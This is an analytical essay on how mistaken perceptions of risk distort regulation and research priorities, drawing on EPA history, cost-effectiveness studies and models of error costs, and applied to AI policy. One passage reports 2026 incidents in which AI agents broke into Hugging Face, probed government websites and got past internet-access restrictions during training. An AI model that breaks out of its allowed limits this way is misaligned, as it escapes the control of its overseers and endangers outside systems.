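### Opposite mistakes in separate decisions

Opposite errors cancel only when they go into the same estimate. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein stress in *Noise* (2021) that errors in separate decisions add up. If an insurer charges one customer too much and another too little by the same amount, its prices are right on average, but it may lose the first customer and lose money on the second customer's policy.

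AI regulators can make the same pair of mistakes. Suppose one office exaggerates the danger of an accurate cancer-screening system and bans it, while another underestimates the danger of a faulty system for setting drug doses and approves it. Even if the two offices are, on average, as strict as they should be, some patients will still miss an early diagnosis and others will receive the wrong dose.

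The committee that estimated two harms at 60 and 50 was 50 too high on the first and 50 too low on the second. The net error is zero, but $50 million of a $110 million budget goes to the wrong harm. People who argue that public fear of one AI risk makes up for official neglect of another are adding up errors across different harms, which is misleading because extra spending against deepfakes doesn't protect anyone from a pandemic.

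### Why politics does not average

Even for a single risk, political institutions rarely act on the average of what people believe. Many decisions depend on a threshold. Suppose a government should ban a use of AI if its expected harm exceeds $20 billion, and the true figure is $10 billion. If 51% of voters accept the public's estimate of $40 billion and 49% accept the experts' estimate of $2.5 billion, the average estimate is $21.6 billion, but the vote turns out as if everyone believed $40 billion, however low the minority's estimate is.

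Thresholds can also make large errors harmless. An agency run by the experts would rightly allow this use of AI, although its estimate is a quarter of the true harm. If the true harm were $100 billion and the two groups estimated it at $50 billion and $25 billion, both would rightly support a ban. If the threshold were $60 billion, both would wrongly oppose the ban, and their agreement might look like good evidence that they were right.

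Vetoes give the decision to whoever is most extreme. Suppose a safety law needs the consent of five bodies, each with an 80% chance of recognising that the law is justified. If they judge independently, all five will consent only 33% of the time (0.8^5). Now suppose any of the five can block a new AI system, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. At least one will object 67% of the time. The same amount of noise would largely disappear in an average, but with vetoes it produces too little regulation in the first case and too much in the second.

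Some people also have more influence than others, and how much more depends on the issue. Caplan notes that educated people vote more often, that politicians have some freedom to depart from what voters want, and that the American public has largely left monetary policy to economists. Judges appointed for life have even more freedom. But he also says that the median respondent to American surveys regularly favours existing policy, which suggests that politicians usually follow public opinion. This evidence is ambiguous, since people may also come to favour whatever policy they are used to.

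*Mises, Bastiat, Public Opinion, and Public Choice* contrasts two accounts of how democracy fails. In one, voters are "right, but ignored", and in the other they are "wrong, but heeded". Both could be true of AI, on different issues. Voters may get their way on a risk that is in the news every week, while officials and company engineers decide a technical question that few voters have heard of.

With the two harms of 10 and 100, the attention each harm gets depends on which group decides about it, even if neither group changes its estimates. If the public decides how seriously to take the smaller harm and experts decide about the larger, society acts as if the harms were 40 and 25, and the smaller one gets 62% of the attention. If the groups swap issues, society acts as if the harms were 2.5 and 50, and the smaller one gets 5%. The correct share is 9%.

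## How perceived risk becomes research and policy priorities

In 1987 the EPA compared the problems it worked on hardest with those its own experts considered most dangerous, and found that they often differed. Its priorities were closer to public opinion. Public concern usually reaches government through the news, elections and legislatures, while expert concern shapes what researchers study, what laboratories test and what standards require. Either can correct a mistake about risk, or turn it into a law or research programme that lasts for decades.

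### From public concern to law

Legislators are more likely to act on a risk when many people worry about it at once. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how many people can come to worry about a risk even if few of them know much about it. In an availability cascade, some people express a belief and others repeat it. The repetition makes the belief easier to recall and so more plausible, which leads still more people to repeat it. A striking event usually starts the process.

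Some people join in because they have little information and reasonably assume that others know more, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Others have doubts but hide them to avoid disapproval, which Kuran and Sunstein call a reputational cascade. The two often reinforce each other.

Suppose the 100 members of a council say in turn whether an AI system is safe, and each has a 70% chance of judging correctly from their own information. The system is safe, but there is a 9% chance that the first two speakers both judge it dangerous (0.3 × 0.3). The third privately thinks it safe, but gives two opinions more weight than her own and also calls it dangerous. Everyone after her reasons in the same way, and this cascade makes the council unanimously wrong. A secret ballot would almost certainly have got the right answer, because the members' individual errors would have averaged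 out.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades on purpose availability entrepreneurs, and find them in government, the media, business and charities. For example, companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise unusually large damages awards, and environmental groups publicise disasters such as Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. Kuran and Sunstein count the reaction to Love Canal among the costly errors, but they think such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Harmful and useful cascades spread in the same way, so telling them apart requires evidence about the risk itself.

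Legislatures can filter out a passing scare, because most proposals never become law. But an error written into law can persist after the public has lost interest. In EPA Journal (1987), Terry Davies of The Conservation Foundation describes how this happened with pollution. Congress didn't trust the EPA to act, so it wrote increasingly detailed laws. Many of the details were unrealistic, which made the agency perform worse and Congress trust it less. Each programme also focused on a narrow task, and some merely moved pollution from one place to another.

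### How the EPA's priorities compared with its experts' rankings

The 1987 comparison, *Unfinished Business*, is the best-documented case of a government agency checking its priorities against expert estimates of risk. About 75 EPA managers and experts assessed 31 environmental problems separately for four kinds of harm: cancer, other health problems, damage to ecosystems, and damage to welfare, such as harm to buildings. The table compares some of their rankings with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986, which covered 15 problems.

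| Problem | EPA experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste | Medium to low risk | High (1st of 15) |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low risk | High (3rd) |
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium risk | High (4th) |
| Indoor air pollution | High risk to health | Low (10th) |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High risk to health | Low (11th) |
| Global warming | High risk to ecosystems and welfare | Low (15th) |

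Chemical waste shows how both groups could have been partly right. The experts agreed that it was very dangerous in some places, but relatively few people lived close enough to be affected. The public seems to have understood this. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, but only 16% thought there was toxic waste near enough to their homes to threaten their health. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, says in EPA Journal that the public lacked some of the experts' information but was also answering a somewhat different question. The experts had deliberately left out most of what people care about besides harm, such as whether those exposed had a choice.

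Three years later, a committee of 39 scientists and other specialists reviewed the comparison. Its report, *Reducing Risk* (EPA Science Advisory Board, 1990), found little correlation between the resources the agency gave each problem and the risk it posed. It traced the mismatch to public concern, which led Congress to pass laws that determined how the EPA spent its money and staff time. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, also blames bureaucratic habits and poor data.

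But the committee also found serious faults in the experts' rankings. Some rankings relied on professional judgement because the data did not exist, and the members who reviewed health risks doubted that anyone could yet rank them accurately. The task force had also defined its 31 problems to match the EPA's existing laws and programmes, so it left out the destruction of natural habitats and species loss, both of which the committee rated as high risks to ecosystems. Because public concern had helped create those programmes, it had indirectly influenced which problems the experts considered.

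The experts' greater concern about global warming looks justified in hindsight. A government that had followed public opinion in the mid-1980s would have made warming its lowest priority.

The mismatch doesn't prove that the EPA was spending its money badly, because the task force estimated the risk that remained after existing controls. Chemical waste might have ranked higher without those controls, in which case moving the money elsewhere could have made it dangerous again.

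A large risk may also be hard to reduce. Suppose one pollutant kills 1,000 people a year and another kills 100, and $10 million would prevent 10 deaths from the first or 50 from the second. The money is better spent on the second, although it is the smaller risk. The committee therefore advised the EPA to look for the greatest opportunities to reduce risk rather than simply spend the most on the greatest risks.

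People can also use expert rankings to advance a political agenda. According to LSU Law, *Unfinished Business* was later used as "a cudgel" in the fight to make all environmental protections pass a cost-benefit test.

### From expert concern to research

Expert concern has sometimes led to effective policy without a public scare first. In the 1980s, scientists at the EPA and in other countries worked towards a consensus on how damage to the ozone layer would affect people and ecosystems. Their work supported negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limited the chemicals responsible. Many experts could check the evidence, and governments had to agree on it to reach a treaty.

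But research can also reinforce the priorities that experts already have. The committee's health specialists rated four problems as relatively high risks, including outdoor air pollution and exposure to chemicals at work, because the data on these were strongest. They thought that pesticide residues on food and toxic chemicals in consumer products might also harm many people, but had less evidence. If funders then pay for more research on the first four problems, the evidence on those improves, while the others remain uncertain and can stay off the list because too few people have studied them.

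The same could happen with AI. A laboratory can test whether a model finds flaws in software, but not how much political power the model's owner will gain. Researchers can therefore publish test scores for cyberattack risk, and companies can use them to set safety thresholds, but concentration of power has no such scores. The specialists in the Delphi study ranked both risks among the most severe. A funder that asks specialists which risks deserve grants also faces the self-selection that can raise ratings in expert surveys.

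Standards can pass on an error in a risk estimate without making it larger. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, the international risk management standard, which advises organisations to rank risks by expected harm and divide their effort in proportion. Suppose a company faces two risks, each with an expected harm of $1 million, but its experts estimate one at $4 million. The company will devote 80% of its effort to that risk instead of 50%, and following the standard carefully won't reveal the mistake.

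### Lives lost through uneven spending

If spending follows mistaken ideas about risk, people may die whom the same money could have saved. The best-known attempt to count such deaths began with *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), which compared 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

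In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, estimated how many lives were being lost because of this pattern. For the 185 measures with national data, they asked experts how widely each was used. In a summary published by the think tank NCPA, Tengs reported that the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same amount on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000 years. Tengs and Graham calculated that this reallocation would prevent 60,200 more deaths a year.

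One case in the summary shows how much a small transfer could achieve. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, while screening black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating those who had it cost $236. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to screening would gain the children a total of 192 years of life, at a loss of about three days of life from the plants (45,000 ÷ 5.4 million × 365).

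The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling raised strong objections when Graham was nominated to oversee federal regulation, and expanded them in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She points out that the 185 measures included 90 environmental ones, of which the EPA had put only 11 into effect. Tengs said that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unused. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 of the 79 unimplemented environmental measures as partly in use, and counted money as available that probably nobody was spending.

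Tengs replied that firms might have adopted some controls voluntarily, as the experts she consulted had suggested. Heinzerling finds this implausible for such expensive controls, because the firm would pay the full cost while most of the benefit went to other people. No regulator had ever proposed the most expensive measure in the original collection, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Agencies had rejected many of the other measures because they seemed to cost more than they were worth, so the political system had filtered out some of the worst ideas.

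She also objected that the study ignored benefits such as preventing non-fatal illness and protecting ecosystems, which are often the purpose of environmental rules. Another objection was that people took Graham's description of the 60,000 deaths as "statistical murder" to be a criticism of federal regulation, even though more than half of the potential gain came from medicine and less than 2% came from moving money between the EPA's own programmes.

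The figure of 60,200 is therefore unreliable, but other data also suggest that costs vary enormously. *Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981) had already found "striking disparities" in the cost per life saved across 57 programmes. This support is only partly independent, because Graham worked on both studies. Neither study shows that people's mistakes about risk caused the disparities. A pollutant may be expensive to control because the equipment is expensive, even if everyone knows exactly how dangerous the pollutant is.

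### Where effort on AI risks goes

To repeat the EPA's comparison for AI, researchers need a common list of risks and a measure of the effort devoted to each. The MIT AI Risk Repository provides a list. Slattery and colleagues compiled it from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of the 1,725 risks they found into 24 categories. The Delphi study used the same categories, so anyone who sorts laws, research papers or grants into them can compare the results with the specialists' estimates.

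Counting documents is a poor way to measure effort, though. A law that mentions privacy, bias and cyberattacks counts once for each, even if it has a firm rule about one and only vague statements about the others. An unenforced law counts as much as an enforced one. Counts of research papers ignore differences in funding. If 200 papers on bias cost $50,000 each and five on cyberattacks cost $4 million each, bias has 40 times as many papers but half the funding. Paper counts also miss any safety work that companies don't publish. Work on one problem can also help with another. Better control of AI agents, for instance, could reduce both accidents and deliberate misuse.

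Recent laws show which risks governments have acted on. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the European Union banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The same law postponed duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that China had introduced rules on AI services that imitate human interaction. New York's RAISE Act places duties on the developers of the most advanced models from January 2027.

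The European law resembles the EPA's priorities in that it acted quickly against a harm with identifiable victims and an obvious culprit, but gave companies more time to deal with less visible harms such as biased hiring. Legislators may have allowed the extra time because those duties were harder to carry out, not because they thought the harms were small. A few prominent laws also can't show how governments as a whole divide their attention.

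The clearest mismatch is in who manages the risks, because strong public concern has not produced the kind of control that most people said they wanted. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, more than half of both American voters and AI experts wanted international bodies to manage the risks. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. Yet Saeri and colleagues say that voluntary self-governance at the leading AI companies, along with regulations aimed at those companies, has so far led efforts to manage many AI risks. The agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 was also voluntary, according to the Associated Press.

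The Delphi panel's specialists judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers, governments and standards bodies most responsible for reducing them. A company that bears only part of the harm has less reason to prevent it. If a $10 million safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but only $5 million of that harm would fall on the company, the safeguard is worthwhile for society but not for the company.

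Some severe risks may also need work outside AI laboratories. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, would do little for the workers it replaces. The panel estimated that environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power each had more than a 10% chance of causing what it defined as a catastrophe, even with practical safeguards.

But if the specialists have exaggerated a risk, a government that gives it less attention than they recommend may be closer to the right amount.

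### How fear can reduce a risk

Decisions about priorities also change the risks. If a feared harm doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell whether the fear was mistaken or led people to prevent the harm, as OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show.

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

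The pauses must have reduced the risk while they lasted, because a model that isn't running can't break into anything. But the September incident happened after training had resumed, so the first pause and the changes made during it had not solved the problem. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. If OpenAI never releases that model, the public record will contain no harm from it, so neither critics nor supporters of the decision could use that record to prove whether it was needed.

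The tests are better evidence than the later absence of harm. If OpenAI published how often the model exceeded its limits and what it did when it exceeded them, outsiders could estimate what harm a release might have caused.

### How complacency and false alarms can increase it

Low estimates of risk can lead to the removal of safeguards. Heinzerling notes that in 1991 an American court overturned the EPA's nationwide ban on asbestos products, partly because it disagreed with the agency's analysis of costs and benefits. This example doesn't show whether the court's judgement was wrong.

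Complacency is most dangerous when the safeguards are the reason for the good record. Suppose a type of AI failure has a 20% chance of happening each year without safeguards and a 2% chance with them. With safeguards, there is about a 90% chance (0.98^5) that it won't happen in five years. After five years without a failure, a new manager may correctly see that the system is safe but conclude that the safeguards are a waste of money, even though removing them would raise the annual risk tenfold.

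False alarms could have a similar effect if people stop listening to warnings. So far, opinion polls give little sign of this for AI. After three years of prominent warnings and no catastrophe, Pew found the same share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2026 as in 2023. Deepfakes caused less trouble in the 2024 elections than many people had feared, but most Americans still worried about them in 2026. But these polls measure concern, and people might remain concerned while becoming less willing to pay for precautions. The many AI incidents reported during those years may also have kept concern high.

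Officials who fear being accused of raising a false alarm may wait too long to act. Suppose each warning has a 10% chance of being correct, and responding costs $1 million but prevents a $100 million loss when the warning is correct. Officials should respond every time, because each response prevents an expected loss of $10 million. But the public may remember only the false alarms, which will make up about nine in ten warnings.

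### How belief in a rival's progress can speed a race

Beliefs about competitors can raise the risk even if everyone agrees about how dangerous AI is. Suppose two companies would each like to test a new model for six months, but would cut this to two if they thought the other was about to release a better one. If each wrongly believes this about the other, both will release their models after two months of testing, even though neither has underestimated the danger of AI.

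Governments have made this mistake with weapons. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, although the United States was actually ahead. This supposed "missile gap" became an argument for building more missiles.

AI companies' beliefs about their rivals can weaken their safety commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change does not show that Anthropic's beliefs about its competitors were mistaken, and a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one.

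Such beliefs can also slow a race. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development and committed his company to accepting outside evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Each company has less reason to hurry if it believes the other will keep its word, and outside evaluators could help check this. Without reliable checks, a company that wrongly suspects its rival of cheating has as much reason to speed up as one that suspects correctly.

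## How priorities should respond to misjudged risk

A government that knows the public has misjudged a risk must decide which estimate to act on. It could use the public's estimate, since the public pays for the policy, or the one best supported by evidence, since public opinion doesn't change the actual danger. The choice is harder with AI because the government often can't tell who has misjudged the risk or in which direction. A hypothetical case in which all the experts agree is a simpler place to start.

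### A town that fears its water

Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asked readers to imagine running environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The town's water contains a natural substance that every resident suspects of causing a high local cancer rate, and each would pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The world's ten best risk assessors, several from a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all officials and are still frightened. Portney asked whether the yearly benefit of removing the substance is $1 million, nothing, or something in between.

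American officials face this question in practice. Sunstein (2005) notes in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that the Safe Drinking Water Act directs agencies to quantify both costs and benefits.

Economists generally measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which gives $1 million. Dudley and Mannix, quoted in Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?*, defend this approach. They think an honest analysis reports what consumers think, "not what the regulator thinks consumers should think", and compare overruling consumers to changing an election result because the voters were biased.

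But an election settles who may decide, whether or not the voters had their facts right, while an estimate of benefits should describe what a policy does for people. The residents of Happyville want less cancer, and the treatment would not reduce it.

The townspeople may still have a right to waste their own money. In Portney's second question, industry caused the contamination, and a lawsuit seeks $1 million a year in damages from the polluter. Someone who would let the town tax itself for a useless treatment plant might well refuse to make a company pay for a harm that no expert can find. A government that charged AI companies for public fear would face the same objection, and it would also reward anyone who could frighten people.

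Economists sometimes call such a danger an imagined risk, as in the title of Robert Pollak's *Imagined Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1998), but the label fits few AI risks. All ten experts agree about Happyville's water, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and its sceptical group put it at 0.12%. An official who treats a disputed risk as imaginary is assuming that the sceptics are right.

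### Fear and behaviour as real costs

People who believe a harmless substance is dangerous can still suffer from fear. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, therefore treats well-being as depending on both actual and perceived risk. *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* also counts mental suffering, and assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, which sometimes means overruling those preferences.

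Suppose $800 of each resident's $1,000 is for the cancers they expect to avoid and $200 is for peace of mind. The treatment prevents no cancers, but if it ends the fear, it is worth $200 to each resident, or $200,000 a year in total. The director should build a plant that costs $150,000 a year but not one that costs $600,000.

This answer holds only if the treatment ends the fear and there is no cheaper remedy. Residents who distrust officials might not believe them when they say the plant works, and so might stay afraid. One alternative remedy is information that corrects people's beliefs. Johansson-Stenman works out when a government should pay for it, but Portney excluded it by assuming that his residents could not be persuaded.

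Johansson-Stenman also considers taxes on things whose dangers people misjudge, such as fatty food. If a snack does 70 cents of damage to the buyer's future health and she thinks it does only 20 cents, a tax of 50 cents leads her to choose as she would if she knew the true damage.

People also act on their fears. In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) consider a town whose residents wrongly believe their tap water is unsafe. They compare a populist director, who goes by the residents' beliefs, with a paternalistic one, who goes by his own. The populist cleans the water. The paternalist may clean it too, because he has to consider how residents will respond. For example, each resident might spend $300 a year on bottled water, and a plant costing $200 per resident might persuade them all to drink from the tap. The plant would then save everyone $100, even though the tap water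 was already safe.

The case for treating the water fails if the residents keep buying bottled water, and it weakens if they don't all share the fear. Salanié and Treich (2005) stress in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* that perceptions vary within the public as well as between the public and experts. If only 600 of the 1,000 residents buy bottled water, the plant saves $180,000 and costs $200,000, so the paternalist should not treat the water.

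Some patients might avoid an accurate AI cancer-screening system because they fear it. An outside audit that found nothing wrong would not make the system any safer, but it could save lives by persuading those patients to use it. Sunstein describes a similar complication in airline security. A technocrat would reject some new measures because they cost billions and may do nothing. Sunstein isn't sure that the technocrat is wrong, but points out that people were afraid to fly. Driving is riskier than flying, so a measure that only reassures travellers could still prevent deaths if fewer of them drive instead.

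Reassurance can also backfire. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz point out that people adjust their behaviour to how safe things seem, for example by driving differently on roads they consider difficult. Similarly, a chatbot might give 50 wrong answers in every 1,000, of which its users catch 40, so that 10 do harm. If the developer cuts the errors to 30 and advertises the improvement, users may check less carefully and catch only 15. The other 15 then do harm, so users are less safe even though the chatbot is more accurate.

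According to *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, the best change in policy often depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, rather than on whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, a hospital might consider an AI system that detects infections, costs $80,000 a year, and would be worth $100,000 a year if nurses trusted it exactly as much as it deserved. Nurses who trust it too much act on its false alarms, and nurses who trust it too little ignore its correct ones. If either mistake would cut the system's value to $60,000, the hospital shouldn't buy it, whichever mistake its nurses make.

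Politicians have less reason to act when the public underestimates a risk. *Public protection against misperceived risks* (Pauly, Kunreuther and Vaupel, 1984) discusses people who underestimate the chance of a flood. Experts may recommend that the government make them buy the right protection, but politicians often ignore this advice or prefer to compensate victims directly. People will probably be annoyed if a politician makes them pay for protection they think they don't need, but they thank politicians who give them money after a flood. Governments could come to treat fraud committed with AI the same way, repaying victims instead of requiring banks to prevent it.

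### How much each error costs

A planner who overestimates a risk spends too much on safeguards, while one who underestimates it allows harm that cheap safeguards would have prevented. A simple model shows which mistake is worse.

Let L be the harm that a risk would do if nobody spent anything on it, and let x be the amount spent. If each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining harm, the harm falls to L·e^(−kx), where k measures how well spending works. The total cost to society is then

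x + L·e^(−kx)

The total is lowest when the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of harm, which happens at x = ln(k·L)/k. A planner with misperception factor m believes the harm is m·L, so he spends ln(k·m·L)/k. This leaves actual harm of 1/(k·m). Subtracting the lowest possible total from the planner's total gives the cost of his mistake:

loss = (1/k)(1/m − 1 + ln m)

The table uses L = 100 and k = 0.1, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The first million then removes about a tenth of the harm.

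| Misperception factor | Spending | Remaining harm | Total cost | Loss from the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.2 | 40 | 49.2 | 16.1 |
| 1 | 23.0 | 10 | 33.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 36.9 | 2.5 | 39.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 46.1 | 1 | 47.1 | 14.0 |

A fourfold underestimate costs about two and a half times as much as a fourfold overestimate, and more than even a tenfold overestimate. A planner who overestimates the risk fourfold spends about $14 million too much, but harm falls from $10 million to $2.5 million. A planner who underestimates it fourfold saves the same $14 million, but harm rises from $10 million to $40 million. The difference nearly disappears for small errors, and being wrong by a factor of 1.1 costs about $45,000 in either direction.

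These results rest on several assumptions:

- The planner misjudges the size of the harm but not how well spending reduces it.
- He can spend more on this risk without taking money from another.
- Precaution costs nothing except money, and a dollar of harm matters as much as a dollar of spending.
- He spends something. With a factor of 0.1 or less this planner would spend nothing, and the loss would stay at $67 million however low his estimate fell.

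The third assumption often fails, because strict rules can also prevent good things. Let x now stand for the strictness of a rule instead of a sum of money. Each increase in strictness might stop more valuable products than the last, so the lost benefits grow at an increasing rate. If they equal e^(ax) − 1 (again in millions of dollars), the two errors cost the same when a = k, and overestimating costs more when a is larger than k. With a = 0.2, and L and k as before, a fourfold overestimate costs $10.6 million and a fourfold underestimate costs $7.8 million.

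The reversal can be starker when a regulator must either approve or ban a product. Suppose a medical AI system brings $30 million in benefits and does $10 million of harm. A regulator who overestimates the harm fourfold bans it, and society loses the $20 million net benefit, while one who underestimates the harm fourfold correctly approves it.

"Better safe than sorry" is therefore good advice about paying for tests and safeguards, where a mistake wastes some money, but much less reliable about banning or delaying useful systems.

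### Whether to favour neglected risks

Effective altruists, who try to find where money and effort do the most good, often argue for working on neglected risks, and the spending model makes their argument precise. Once a planner with misperception factor m has spent what he thinks is right, one more dollar prevents 1/m dollars of harm. It prevents $4 of harm if he underestimates the risk fourfold, and 25 cents if he overestimates it fourfold. Moving a dollar from the overestimated risk to the underestimated one can prevent an extra $3.75 of harm without increasing the budget. A society that spends the right total can still gain a lot by correcting how it ranks risks.

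The gain shrinks as funding increases. In the example with a factor of 0.25, the next $14 million does more good than it costs, but spending beyond that does not.

The argument's main weakness is that the donor has to know which risks people underestimate, and the donor can't infer this from low spending. Sometimes people spend little on a large risk because nobody knows how to reduce it. If L is $100 million but k is only 0.005, the first dollar prevents 50 cents of harm. The right amount to spend is then nothing, although the risk is as large as the one in the table. Research might still find a better method, but that is a different reason to spend money.

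Donors also misjudge risks. If 100 risks all receive the right amount of money, and a donor overestimates half of them and underestimates the rest, the risks that look most neglected to her will be the ones she overestimates most. Her largest overestimate is likely to grow with the number of obscure risks she examines.

People who work on extinction and people who work on biased hiring systems can both believe that their own subject gets too little attention, so a survey of their opinions can't settle which subjects are neglected. A cheap measure that clearly works but few people have adopted is better evidence of neglect, because it shows what the next dollar could achieve.

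### False alarms and missed warnings

Collections of past cases can't easily show how common false alarms are, so it is hard to learn from them whether societies more often ignore real dangers or act on false ones. The European Environment Agency has reviewed cases that people call false alarms, and critics of precaution have their own lists of needless scares.

In an invented example, officials act on 1,000 warnings, of which 600 are mistaken. Critics publicise 50 as false alarms, but a careful review finds that only five of them were. The review discredits the critics' list, but the 10% it found to be false alarms is far below the true share of 60% among all the warnings. Histories of ignored warnings are also incomplete, because few people write about a warning that everyone rightly ignored. A ban can also leave a warning untested, as when a chemical is taken off the market before anyone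 knows whether it is harmful.

How cautious to be depends on what each mistake costs, so even a perfect count would not settle it. Suppose ten of 100 possible AI hazards are real. A cautious regulator restricts nine of the real ones and 30 of the harmless ones, while a permissive regulator restricts five of each. Missing a real hazard costs $20 million more than restricting it would have.

| Cost of each needless restriction | Cautious regulator's mistakes | Permissive regulator's mistakes |
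|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $80 million | $110 million |
| $5 million | $170 million | $125 million |

The two regulators do equally well when a needless restriction costs $3.2 million. If it costs less, the cautious regulator does better, even though 30 of its 39 restrictions are needless. Counting needless restrictions therefore can't show that a regulator is too cautious unless someone also measures their cost.

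Missed warnings may also reduce public trust. Lofstedt (2004) considers regulatory scandals the most important reason for the decline of public trust in Europe. His examples include mad cow disease, contaminated blood in France, and the dioxin that entered Belgian food through animal feed in 1999. People who have lived through such a scandal have some reason to doubt officials who reassure them. Happyville's residents could remain afraid because their officials once ignored a warning.

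Governments are also cautious about some dangers and relaxed about others. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* contrasts European regulators' growing commitment to precaution with American regulators' insistence on weighing costs against benefits. Yet the United States applied the precautionary principle to terrorism, spending heavily to reduce risks that nobody could establish with certainty. Precaution gives little guidance when both choices are dangerous. Delaying a medical AI system avoids the harm it might do but leaves some patients without a diagnosis.

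### Who should decide

Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, and Sunstein both wanted priorities among risks to be set by experts with some protection from political pressure. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) examines Sunstein's version in detail. Sunstein thinks people's mistakes about risk come largely from mental shortcuts, and he argues that democracies should respond "to people's values, not to their blunders". He supports the American system in which a central office can reject regulations that fail a cost-benefit test.

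In this system, experts estimate the harm, and the agency infers the public's values from what people pay to avoid risk. If workers accept an extra $90 a year for a job that raises their yearly chance of death by 1 in 100,000, they value preventing one death at $9 million. An agency could multiply that figure by the number of deaths experts expect an AI system to cause.

Christiansen and Hallsson doubt that this method captures people's values. It applies choices people make in the labour market to quite different parts of life, and the biases that distort judgements of risk probably distort these valuations too. Some people reject the idea of pricing public goods and answer surveys with zero or an absurdly large sum. Analysts usually throw such answers away, so the final figure leaves out those people's values.

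Christiansen and Hallsson also point out that scientific evidence often supports a range of probabilities, and that scientists have no special authority to choose a number within it. For gene-edited crops or pesticides, the range may be too narrow for the choice to matter much. But the worried and sceptical forecasters' estimates differ enough to support anything from light rules to a halt in AI development. Christiansen and Hallsson assume that experts agree, so even their points in favour of experts apply only weakly to extinction risk.

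Officials also make mistakes. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein describes opponents of paternalism who think that officials often know too little to be trusted, and that an apparent mistake may be a preference the officials don't understand. An AI regulator that depends on companies for its information would be especially at risk of knowing too little.

Slovic and the legal scholar Dan Kahan, with several colleagues, attack Sunstein's idea of a blunder. Under their theory of cultural cognition, people judge the facts about a risk in ways that protect their view of how society should work. People who favour free markets and established authority tend to think industry is safe, while egalitarians tend to think it is dangerous. Slovic, Kahan and their colleagues argue that experts who dismiss such beliefs as irrational are overriding people's values.

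An experiment by Kahan and colleagues, which Christiansen and Hallsson describe, supports the psychological part of this theory. Participants interpreted a table of results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. When it was about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped mainly if the right answer suited their politics. Careful thinking sometimes helps people defend a mistaken belief instead of correcting it.

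The political conclusion is less convincing. Christiansen and Hallsson imagine people who dislike industry and sincerely accept that a chemical is harmless, but still want to restrict it. These people would be acting on general hostility to industry, which is a poor reason to restrict something harmless. If people who favour free markets accepted that a chemical was deadly and still opposed any limits, they would be disregarding its victims. Kahan and Slovic later conceded that they had overstated their position if they had seemed to say democracies must respect every culturally based belief about risk, however mistaken.

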